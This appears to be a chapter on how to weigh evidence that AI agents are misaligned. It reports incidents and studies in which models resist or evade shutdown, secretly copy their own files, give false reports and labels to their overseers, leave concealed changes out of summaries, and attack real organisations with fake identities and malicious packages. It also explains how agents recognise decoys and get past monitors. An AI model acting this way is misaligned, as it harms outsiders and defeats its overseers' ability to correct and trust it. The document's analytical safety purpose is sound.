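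Suppose an agent has to run 40 checks on a program but can run only 37 because a file is missing, and it reports that the checks passed without mentioning the missing file. The error message is in the log, but perhaps hundreds of steps back, so the agent may have lost track of it. Anyone who asks for 40 checks wants to know that three did not run, so the second premise is fairly safe. The fourth premise is doubtful if the user asked for a two-line summary.

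An agent can also use a request for a summary as a pretext for concealment. In one run of the simulated company, Gemini replaced the data for the planned change with zeros so that the training would leave the other model unchanged. In its reasoning before reporting, Gemini considered mentioning the zeros but decided against it because the instructions called for a summary of operations. It then reported a successful run with no errors.

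Asking the agent directly is an easy check, but an honest answer doesn't rule out misalignment. When the project lead asked whether the summary had left out any local changes, Gemini admitted what it had done. In another run, it reasoned that it could confess to trigger an investigation and stall the project. A false answer would be stronger evidence than an omission from the summary, because brevity couldn't explain it.

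An agent that writes its output to a temporary file and deletes the file at the end has destroyed a record of its actions, but a careful programmer would also clean up this way. The deletion alone is weak evidence of concealment because the agent may have had no reason to think that anyone wanted the file. An investigator can check whether the agent deleted all its temporary files or only the one that recorded an unauthorised command. The timing of the deletion can also help distinguish concealment from routine cleanup. In one simulation, Gemini deleted files after learning that it could lose the right to make changes because it had made unauthorised ones, which is hard to explain as routine cleanup.

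Lynch and colleagues ran these simulations with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI agent plays the human colleagues of the model under test. That agent makes false statements throughout, but it isn't deceiving its overseers, because the researchers told it to play people who don't exist. A false report to the researchers themselves would be different, since the role doesn't require one.

The team tested this by asking the auditing agent to end by labelling the model under test as "compliant" or "non-compliant" with its instructions. The models had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt warned that this label would be used to train such refusals away, auditors running on Claude Opus 4.6 falsely answered "compliant" in all ten runs. When "compliant" was the label that would count against the refusals, none of the three models tested as auditors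 gave a false label in 30 runs. The consequence of each label evidently influenced which one the auditors gave.

A simpler experiment, in which models only labelled finished transcripts, shows how to test for innocent explanations. Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label in 85.6% of calls. Some of these labels may have come from a loose reading of "compliant", since a model that refuses a harmful order may be complying with a higher rule. When the definition excluded this reading, the rate fell to 6.7%, and Mythos Preview mostly gave no valid label.

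The models might also have given the false label because both available labels were bad. So the team restored the original definition and added an option to decline. Several Claude models still gave the false label, at rates from 4.4% for Mythos Preview to 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6. These cases are the hardest to explain innocently, because the models had a permitted way to object.

### False identities in a British cyber test

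In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents had deceived real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents running on seven models had to solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, mostly in a sustained effort by one agent.

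That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created several false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When another user called the code malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing. It then submitted a new malicious version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

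The agent knew what it had written and gave a false account of it, so the first and third premises hold. The second needs adjusting, because the agent misled outsiders rather than its overseers at AISI. The fourth is the most doubtful. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it was playing an attacker without instructions to leave real people alone. It judged in its reasoning that the website was probably real, yet it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. Anthropic similarly found that, in a separate incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

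AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the task and that deception was a by-product. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its actions were real.

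For the maintainer, the false identities and false excuse were close to conclusive evidence that the contribution was hostile, whatever was behind it. For AISI, the same lies are strong evidence that Mythos 5 will sometimes deceive outsiders to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that it had a goal of its own. The conduct still conflicts with Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Semafor points out that, under those principles, Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive".

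### The dispute over shutdown

An agent that stops people from turning it off seems to be pursuing a goal of its own. Palisade Research, a group that studies whether people can keep control of AI, reported in 2025 that several models did this. It gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down their machine. Some disabled the shutdown script and carried on. In the first tests, OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs.

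In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models had conflicting instructions. A model told to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown can't do both, and the instructions may not make clear which takes priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and made the priority progressively clearer.

Palisade published results from further tests of 13 models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable of these, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they were not told to allow it. When they were told to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

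| What the prompt said about shutdown | Grok 4 avoided shutdown | Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% to 95% | 93% |
| Allow it | 72% | 16% |
| Allow it even if the task is unfinished | 67% | – |
| It takes priority over every other instruction | 2% | 0% |

The columns are not directly comparable because Palisade counted runs in which the model went on to answer more problems, while Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any response other than immediate compliance, including looking around the file system. Their clearest prompt, which also explained how to comply, eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini as well, but they did not test Grok 4, which had resisted most.

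Two more of their results are evidence against a survival drive. Gemini still complied in all 1,000 runs when the prompt added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown came after the maths problems instead of during them, whereas a model with a survival drive should resist shutdown then too.

In one contrary result, Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again. A mild preference for survival that clear instructions override would fit both sets of results. Both would also fit if models treated such a dramatic warning as part of a puzzle, as Gemini's reasoning often suggested.

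Palisade's researchers also think that the models resisted mostly to finish the task, but the two sides differ over how reassuring that is. If one sentence in a prompt can stop the behaviour, developers still control what the agent is trying to do. But staying switched on helps with almost any task, so an agent might resist for the same reason in a situation where nobody thought to include such an instruction. Thorstad argues that the experiment gives little support to fears of catastrophe, because it is one study of one harmless task and the problem lay largely with one model. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported shutdown resistance on a physical robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions again reduced the resistance without eliminating it.

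Resistance to shutdown, like acting outside the task, is stronger evidence when the model has been given clear instructions. If models that are only trying to finish their task count as healthy, and about 90% of them resist without such instructions, resistance has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.1. With clear instructions, no resistance in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%. At that rate, the ratio could be as high as 333, and it could be higher if the true rate is lower. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a ratio of 333 would mean a 25% chance that something is wrong.

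### When an agent has good reason not to stop

A shutdown message may be an attack. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in response to 26 of 32 fake requests, while Anthropic's Fable 5 stopped in response to one. But Fable 5 also failed to comply with 23.0% of genuine requests on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, when it had no way to check who had sent them.

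In its main experiment, the team gave agents a tool for checking a request's signature. In 63,000 tests on seven models, agents failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the set of tasks. Fable 5's failure rate on Terminal-Bench 2 fell to zero. The rate for Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model with public weights, fell from 47.5% to 11.7%.

Refusal after a successful check is better evidence that something is wrong, because doubt about the sender no longer explains it. In recorded sessions from real developers, 60.8% of the failures came after the tool had confirmed the request, or about 0.9% of all tests on those sessions. Some agents gave unfinished work as their reason. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed one request and then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its fix. Other agents agreed to stop but chose the wrong command, "defer", which accounted for 18.5%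 of the failures that the team could classify in these sessions.

The experiment covers only how agents respond to a shutdown request, not whether they try to prevent one. Disabling a shutdown mechanism should be stronger evidence than continuing the task, because the agent has to find the mechanism and act against it. In 77% of the failures in runs without a signature check, the agent simply kept working.

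When a model protects another model, it is less obviously trying to finish its job. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study that found models doing this. The researchers suggest that models may be imitating human loyalty from their training data, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

### How much one transcript should change a view

In the most disturbing shutdown case in Lynch and colleagues' collection, Gemini played an agent with wide permissions and instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began the shutdown, Gemini copied its memory files to a public site. The operator told it to remove the copy. Gemini removed the visible request for readers to preserve its files, made a secret copy, and decided in its reasoning not to disclose it. The instruction to remove the copy was clear, Gemini knew what it had done,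 and no summary format or assigned role required the secrecy.

This is very strong evidence about that run, but weaker evidence about how Gemini usually behaves, because the researchers were looking for failures. They wrote scenarios, adjusted them against particular models, and chose the clearest transcripts to publish.

Suppose that an ordinary model does something like this in one run in 1,000 and a dangerous one does it in one run in ten. If a researcher picks a single run at random and sees the behaviour, the likelihood ratio is 100. But if the researcher searches 5,000 runs for the worst one, even the ordinary model has a 99.3% chance of producing an example, so finding one barely distinguishes the two models.

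Repeating a fixed scenario recovers some of the lost information. Gemini intervened secretly in 11 of 20 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 74%. The behaviour was therefore not a rare accident in that scenario, though the rate in other settings could be far lower. Another published transcript shows Claude Opus 4.5 helping a hesitant employee to leak safety results after the company had blocked the model's own attempts. In 20 runs of a revised version of that scenario, Opus 4.5 never itself sent confidential material outside the company. That count excluded leaks by an employee whom the model had helped, so it doesn't show how often the model would coach an employee again.

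Lynch and colleagues think a test transcript should change one's view of the risk in real use only to the extent that a similar situation could plausibly arise there and the model would behave the same way outside a test. They chose their main cases from runs in which the model didn't mention being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

A company that monitors 5,000 sessions a day can catch even rare behaviour, so a single case of an agent secretly copying itself may be weak evidence of how the model usually behaves. Someone still has to find the copy and work out why that agent made it.

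## Telling misalignment from hijacking, error and obedience

When a coding agent uses a planted cloud key, the company running it may want to conclude that:

- the act was forbidden;
- the session should stop;
- the model is misaligned.

Showing that an agent did something forbidden, deciding to stop its session and concluding that its model is misaligned all require different evidence. A clear rule and a good log are usually enough to show that the act was forbidden. The decision to stop the session also depends on how much disruption stopping would cause. If it would only delay the work by an hour, even a 10% chance of an attack may justify it. Misalignment is a claim about the model's dispositions, which it brings to every session. A company can therefore be almost certain that an agent did something forbidden and still know very little about those dispositions.

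### Four causes behind one alarm

Suppose a company runs a million sessions and 1,000 of them set off the alarm on the planted key. The table breaks those 1,000 down by cause, using invented figures. An honest error means the agent misunderstood which credentials belong to its project. The last row counts sessions where nothing was wrong, for example because the user asked the agent to test every key it found.

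| What was going on | Sessions | Share of these that raise the alarm | Alarms | Share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 100 | 50% | 50 | 5% |
| Compromise | 300 | 50% | 150 | 15% |
| Honest error | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 20% |
| Overeagerness | 59,000 | 1% | 590 | 59% |
| Nothing wrong | 930,600 | about 1 in 93,000 | 10 | 1% |

If honest errors and overeager actions count as something wrong, an alarm means a 99% chance that something is wrong. The most common cause accounts for 59% of alarms, and misalignment for 5%. An alarm makes misalignment and compromise each 500 times more probable than before, but both were rare to begin with.

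A more reliable alarm would hardly help, since eliminating all ten false alarms would raise misalignment's share only from 5% to 5.05%. The company needs evidence that is more likely under one cause than under the others. Suppose the agent also tries the key on the payroll system, which has nothing to do with its task. If half of misaligned agents and half of hijacked agents would do that, but only 1% of the rest, the probability of misalignment rises to 23% and that of hijacking to 69%. If a complete log then rules out injected instructions, the probability of misalignment rises to 76%.

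### Four attacks on real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is the best-documented attempt to separate such causes. It examines four incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations during tests, and covers seven runs in all, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional network and retrieve secret text, the flag. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope.

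Claude Mythos 5 carried out the most serious attack. It read in a document on the fictional network that staff would install a certain Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, so the model decided to publish malicious code under that name and wait for its target to install it. To register with PyPI it needed an email address, and to get an email address it needed a phone number. It spent hundreds of steps looking for a number and tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for one, then found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely test new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.

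In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it came across a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional company's. It downloaded the email addresses of the real company's users, took chat histories and deleted an account. The same company was also attacked in three other runs of the exercise.

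An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target machine when the exercise's 24-hour limit expired and the machine shut down. While looking for it, the model reached the internet. It used about 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) reasoning about whether this was the real internet, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then assumed that neighbouring addresses were other contestants' targets and broke into one. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

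The fourth incident dates from January 2026 but was discovered only in August, because the first search had missed some transcripts. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run. It then got into an outsider's machine, found a password there that gave it full control, collected further credentials and read one person's personal information. Anthropic regards this incident as less worrying than the other three and has studied it less closely. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

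### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In its July report on the first three incidents, Anthropic leaned towards operational failure as the explanation. The models' capture-the-flag prompts instructed them to attack and told them that they had no internet access. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear proof of a real one. On this reading, the models attacked because they were following instructions and believed, wrongly but arguably reasonably, that the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting.

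By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault for biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what one is doing, and recklessness means persisting with a task even when this could cause harm. The company also withdrew its earlier account of the models' beliefs, writing that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

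The revised reading is still much milder than the claim that the model has a goal of its own. Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued any goal besides getting the flag, worked with other agents, or tried to hide what they had done.

An incident can involve both a containment failure and an alignment failure, because how an agent got out is a separate question from why it then attacked someone. AISI investigated the two separately after its own incident with Mythos 5. AISI (2026) writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says he thinks people have lumped together incidents with different causes, since OpenAI's agents found their own way out while Anthropic's and Meta's were connected by accident.

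Biased reasoning also makes honest error harder to identify. An agent that mistakes a real server for a fake one has made an honest error if good evidence would change its mind. If it holds on to that belief because the belief lets it continue what it was doing, correcting the belief may not change its behaviour.

### Looking for injected instructions

To check for hijacking, an investigator searches everything the agent read before the act for text that might have prompted it. The investigator can then delete any suspicious passage and rerun the agent from the same point. If the agent still acts the same way, something else probably caused the act.

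Anthropic's account of the four incidents describes no injected instructions, and the prompts' request for a break-in is enough to explain the attacks. The document about the missing Python package only gave Mythos 5 a method for the break-in it had already been asked to carry out.

This check is only as reliable as the log. It also looks for instructions, so it can miss material in the environment that misleads an agent without containing any. In the real company's system, Opus 4.7 found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com" (CTF stands for "capture the flag"). Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them there. The accounts made a real company look like part of an exercise, though nobody was trying to steer Opus 4.7 with them.

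### Re-running with edited evidence

The most direct way to test whether a belief caused an act is to change the belief. Researchers cut off a transcript at a chosen step, edit what the model has just read, and let the model continue many times. Another model then classifies the continuations. If a false belief caused an attack, correcting the belief should prevent it.

| Model | What the researchers changed | What the model then did |
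|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the PyPI plan | Added signs that the target was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of re-runs instead of about 11%, but still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never used the original route to upload the package, but in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated one |
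| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | It acted against the company in 67% of re-runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Research model, about to stop | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | It stopped in 0% of re-runs, compared with 5.5% before |

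Opus 4.7 already thought the company was real, so further proof made no difference. It was mistaken about what it had permission to do, and correcting that mistake mostly stopped the behaviour. This is consistent with an error, though a careless one, because the model questioned whether it was authorised in only 1.5% of re-runs.

Honest error is a worse explanation of what Mythos 5 did. Better evidence changed how it described its target without clearly changing its actions. In one re-run, it noted that the package site looked like the real one or a very complete simulation, then wrote "proceeding regardless" and continued. It mostly stopped when the evidence that the target was real was unambiguous, so that evidence did affect its behaviour. But a model that stops only when it is certain of doing harm is reckless, even without any intent to harm.

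The timing of a reminder also mattered. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of re-runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. A company that tests a model just after stating the rules could easily overestimate how well the model will follow them later.

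Re-runs also removed much of the reassurance that Anthropic had drawn from the research model's decision to stop. When re-run from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time, and within 500 about 94%. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely.

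The research model persisted partly because it had no way to end the task. When researchers gave it a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 was also inclined to stop but couldn't. This doesn't excuse either attack, but it suggests that a working way to stop might have prevented both.

Edited transcripts cannot reproduce the original environment perfectly. They also start partway through, with the model's earlier misconduct still in view, which may be part of why it attacks. Anthropic therefore trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate. The 45% for Mythos 5 is not a good estimate of how often it would attack in a fresh session, but it is informative that the rate did not clearly change when the evidence did.

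### Asking fresh copies to judge the same evidence

To test for bias, researchers can show each output the model saw to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 classified 79% of these outputs as probably coming from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly interpreted the output as a sign of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address whether it was real in the other 27%.

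For the research model, the comparison covered only the period when it was reasoning about whether the internet was real. Fresh copies classified 66% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, compared with 31% for the original.

Part of this gap may be legitimate. The original models had a prompt that denied them internet access, and the fresh copies did not see it. Anyone with good reason to think they are in a simulation should read a realistic web page differently from someone without that reason. The fresh copies were also answering a direct question, while the original models were working on something else.

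But the prompt cannot justify ignoring the evidence forever. Suppose a model starts out 99.9% sure that its surroundings are simulated. Ten independent signs of the real internet, each twice as likely there as in a simulation, should bring it to about even odds. Mythos 5 saw far more than ten such signs, although many of them were not independent. A further test could give the fresh copies the original prompt as well, to show how much of the gap comes from the prompt and how much from the model's commitment to its plan.

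### Follow-up questions

Researchers can also pause a transcript and ask the model about it. In one case, they asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and to nearly zero around the time the model published the package.

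Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the exchange as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

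Opus 4.7's answers fit the edited transcripts. It said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When asked about its bias in assessing the internet, the research model always admitted at least some, and in 28% of answers it switched to saying that the internet was real.

The wording of a question can push a model towards an answer. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had authorised it to access a real company's system, it conceded every time that nobody had. It may have noticed its mistake, or inferred the right answer from the question. An admission under questioning is therefore poor evidence of what the model thought during the attack. Contradictory answers are more useful, because at least one of them is not an honest report.

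### Reading internal activations

Anthropic used two tools to interpret activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A natural language autoencoder produces a paragraph describing what the activations seem to represent. The template lens measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a given word.

Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, though nothing in the surrounding text did. The template lens showed signs of words such as "perhaps" slightly more often when the model was calling its environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than in matched text (8.2%). Of 2,430 answers in which the model had denied doing harm, 103 came with repeated signs of rationalisation.

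Anthropic describes these results as weak evidence. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and one such as "building a justification for continuing" might only summarise an answer in which the model argues for continuing. The 19% would also be easier to interpret beside the rate for sessions that really were simulated. If the tool often describes convincing simulations as real, the finding provides little evidence about hidden doubts.

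Evidence from activations does not depend on a model's honesty, but Anthropic puts most trust in the written reasoning and the follow-up answers because researchers have more experience interpreting them. For Mythos 5, this means the most familiar evidence depends on the model's own account, which may be unreliable. The edited transcripts are stronger evidence of recklessness, because they let researchers compare the model's words with its actions.

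### From seven runs to a model's dispositions

To find out how much of the fault lay in the models, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. In 82% of runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system. Two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

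The absolute rates may be too high, because an AI auditor ran the exercises and tried to elicit bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real work presents a model with an impossible task and vague limits. The difference between models is more useful, but a harmful run is only about two and a half times as likely from Mythos 5 as from the later two models, so a single run is weak evidence of which kind of model produced it.

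A simplified version of the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face distinguished between models much better. None of the eight production models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs.

The simulated exercises are also hard to interpret because, in every run where a model did severe harm, it had correctly concluded that its surroundings were fake in some way. An agent that attacks a target it correctly believes is fake may be playing along with an exercise. However, Mythos 5 had used the same reasoning on the real internet.

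In the separate incident at AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replicated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

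That advice seems right for Mythos 5, since researchers have shown that its claims about simulation did not reliably control its behaviour. It is less clearly right for the later models, which have not had the same scrutiny. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

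Training records are also evidence about dispositions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on some impossible tasks where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. The company released the other version, partly because its staff found it more usable. Researchers later took a copy from midway through Mythos 5's training and trained it on more of these tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, while the released model scored 4.1. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but now thinks leaving those tasks out was a mistake.

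Together with the replications, this supports the claim that Mythos 5 had a disposition its developers did not want, but not the larger claim that it had goals of its own. Anthropic's overall view of the danger changed only modestly. Its *System Card* (2026) for the next model describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", partly because of the incidents.

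### The lesson of the signing chimpanzees

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticise how researchers infer bad intentions from AI behaviour. They compare research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers collected such feats without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs, and that Nim might have been signing until he got what he wanted.

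Summerfield and colleagues think that work on scheming also relies too much on striking anecdotes. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. People who repeat it often omit that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. Without the prompts, nobody can tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to studies that lack controls. In one study, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers told them to. The result was meant to show that models can hide their abilities, but it is equally good evidence that they follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether a model that vacillates between completing its task and shutting down would vacillate just as much between recommending two desserts. If it did, the alarm would come from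 the story around the result rather than from the model's behaviour.

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) later built 400 scenarios in which they could separately change the agent's long-term goal, the pressure on it, the hints it received and the oversight it was under. Giving the agent a long-term goal increased scheming the most. That partly supports the critics, because pursuing a goal assigned by researchers is closer to obedience than pursuing one the agent found by itself. But some agents schemed even with every influence switched off. The scheming rates are still weak evidence about ordinary use, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it.

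Summerfield and colleagues also criticise mentalistic language, such as "pretending" or "understands that it is scheming". They accept that such words are sometimes reasonable, but want evidence for the mental state they imply. Deception, for instance, requires that the agent privately keeps an accurate picture of the facts while it misleads someone. They compare a model in a fictional scenario to an actor playing a gangster, whose crimes on stage do not predict his behaviour at home.

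This objection most weakens the reassuring reading of Anthropic's incidents. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude "believed" it was in a simulation. That attributes a mental state to the model just as much as saying it wants power, and it rested on the model's own account. The September analysis addresses the criticism better because it includes re-runs with and without each change, comparisons between models, and a list of every method's weaknesses.

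### Why deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why even a complete transcript may not show whether a model is deceiving anyone. They use examples to distinguish levels of deception. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog that doesn't need the toilet may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. Of these, only the bluff is strategic deception, the kind that makes advanced AI dangerous.

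A model's behaviour can look like a deliberate bluff but be a learned habit, like the dog's whining. In one experiment, training rewarded a model for favouring certain nationalities when it summarised loan applications, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people. To tell which, Smith and colleagues recommend making small changes to the model's situation and checking whether its behaviour changes with its beliefs, much as Anthropic did with its edited transcripts.

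A model playing a deceptive character in a fictional scenario may not intend to mislead anyone. A prompt may also change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its answers elsewhere may still be honest.

Both problems arise with Mythos 5's references to a "simulated internet". The model was playing a contestant in a hacking exercise and had been told in its prompt that there was no internet access. The drop in its admissions of possible harm is what one would expect if a long transcript had gradually changed its belief. The higher rate of admissions in its "private" notes looks more like a bluff, because what it admitted depended on the audience. However, that effect was fairly small, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. These statements are best described as "unreliable", which covers both self-deception and something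 closer to lying.

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers need examples they can confidently label before they can establish that a deception detector works. This limits what activation readings can add in a disputed case. If a reading indicates that Mythos 5 had hidden doubts, researchers have no independent record of its doubts to check the reading against.

### When one act is enough

Summerfield and colleagues argue that we need to know how often an AI would commit a severe act, even when the worry is catastrophe. They give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call could be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern can show which. They also object to accepting weaker evidence because the stakes are high, since an outcome's importance does not make it more probable.

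High stakes can still justify acting on a lower probability. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, before it had identified the three incidents. It did not need to estimate a rate first, because stopping for a false alarm would have caused some delay, while continuing through a real one could have led to more break-ins. Rarity is also less reassuring at scale, since a company that runs a million sessions a day should expect a one-in-a-million act about once a day.

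A single act can also disprove a claim that something never happens. Anthropic's pre-release tests had shown no sign of misalignment this severe, and the incidents revealed that gap, however rare they were. The company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its scope.

The critics are right that conclusions about a model's dispositions need repeated tests, for good behaviour as well as bad. In July, one transcript showed the research model stopping by itself and one showed Mythos 5 uploading malicious code. Anthropic then re-ran or simulated the situations and found that the restraint was rare and the harm common, which nobody could have learned from the two original transcripts.

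## Agents that recognise decoys

The likelihood ratios so far apply only if an agent treats a planted key like any other key. An agent that knows the key is fake may leave it alone, or may use it because it expects that to do no harm. Whether the alarm goes off then depends on what the agent believes about the key as well as on its dispositions.

A decoy that raises no alarm can have several explanations:

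- The agent never met the decoy. This happened with the small attacking agent that found a real weakness easier to reach than the bait around it.
- The agent met the decoy and recognised it.
- The agent suspected that the whole session was a test, and behaved accordingly.
- The agent took the key for a real one and left it alone because its task didn't call for it.

Only the last of these is the good behaviour that silence seems to show.

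Evaluation awareness is an agent's belief, stated or not, that someone is testing it. An agent with that belief may behave well for an entire session, whereas an agent that recognises one decoy may avoid it and take the real key in the next folder. OpenAI separates the two when it grades one of its tests, in which a model works on a very hard hacking exercise beside a planted service, the honeypot, that it has no permission to attack. A second model reads the first one's reasoning, with instructions that general awareness of an evaluation "is not by itself awareness of the honeypot" (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

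A complete log usually shows whether the agent came across the decoy key. If the agent found the decoy and left it alone, a security team can check whether it took real keys that it also had no permission to use. If it took the real keys and left only the decoy, it probably recognised the fake. If it took none of them, it may have shown restraint or suspected a test.

### What avoidance does to the odds

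Suppose a decoy catches 90% of bad agents and one healthy agent in 1,000. An alarm then multiplies the odds that something is wrong by 0.9/0.001, or 900. The likelihood ratio for silence is the chance of silence in a bad session (10%) divided by the chance in a healthy one (99.9%), or about 0.10.

If nine in ten of the bad agents that would have taken the bait recognise it and stay away, the decoy catches only 9% of bad agents. The last two rows of the table are for an investigator who already thought there was a 10% chance that an agent was bad, perhaps because of something odd in its log.

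| | No agent recognises the decoy | Nine in ten bad agents avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 900 | 90 |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Suspicion after an alarm | 99% | 91% |
| Suspicion after silence | 1.1% | 9.2% |

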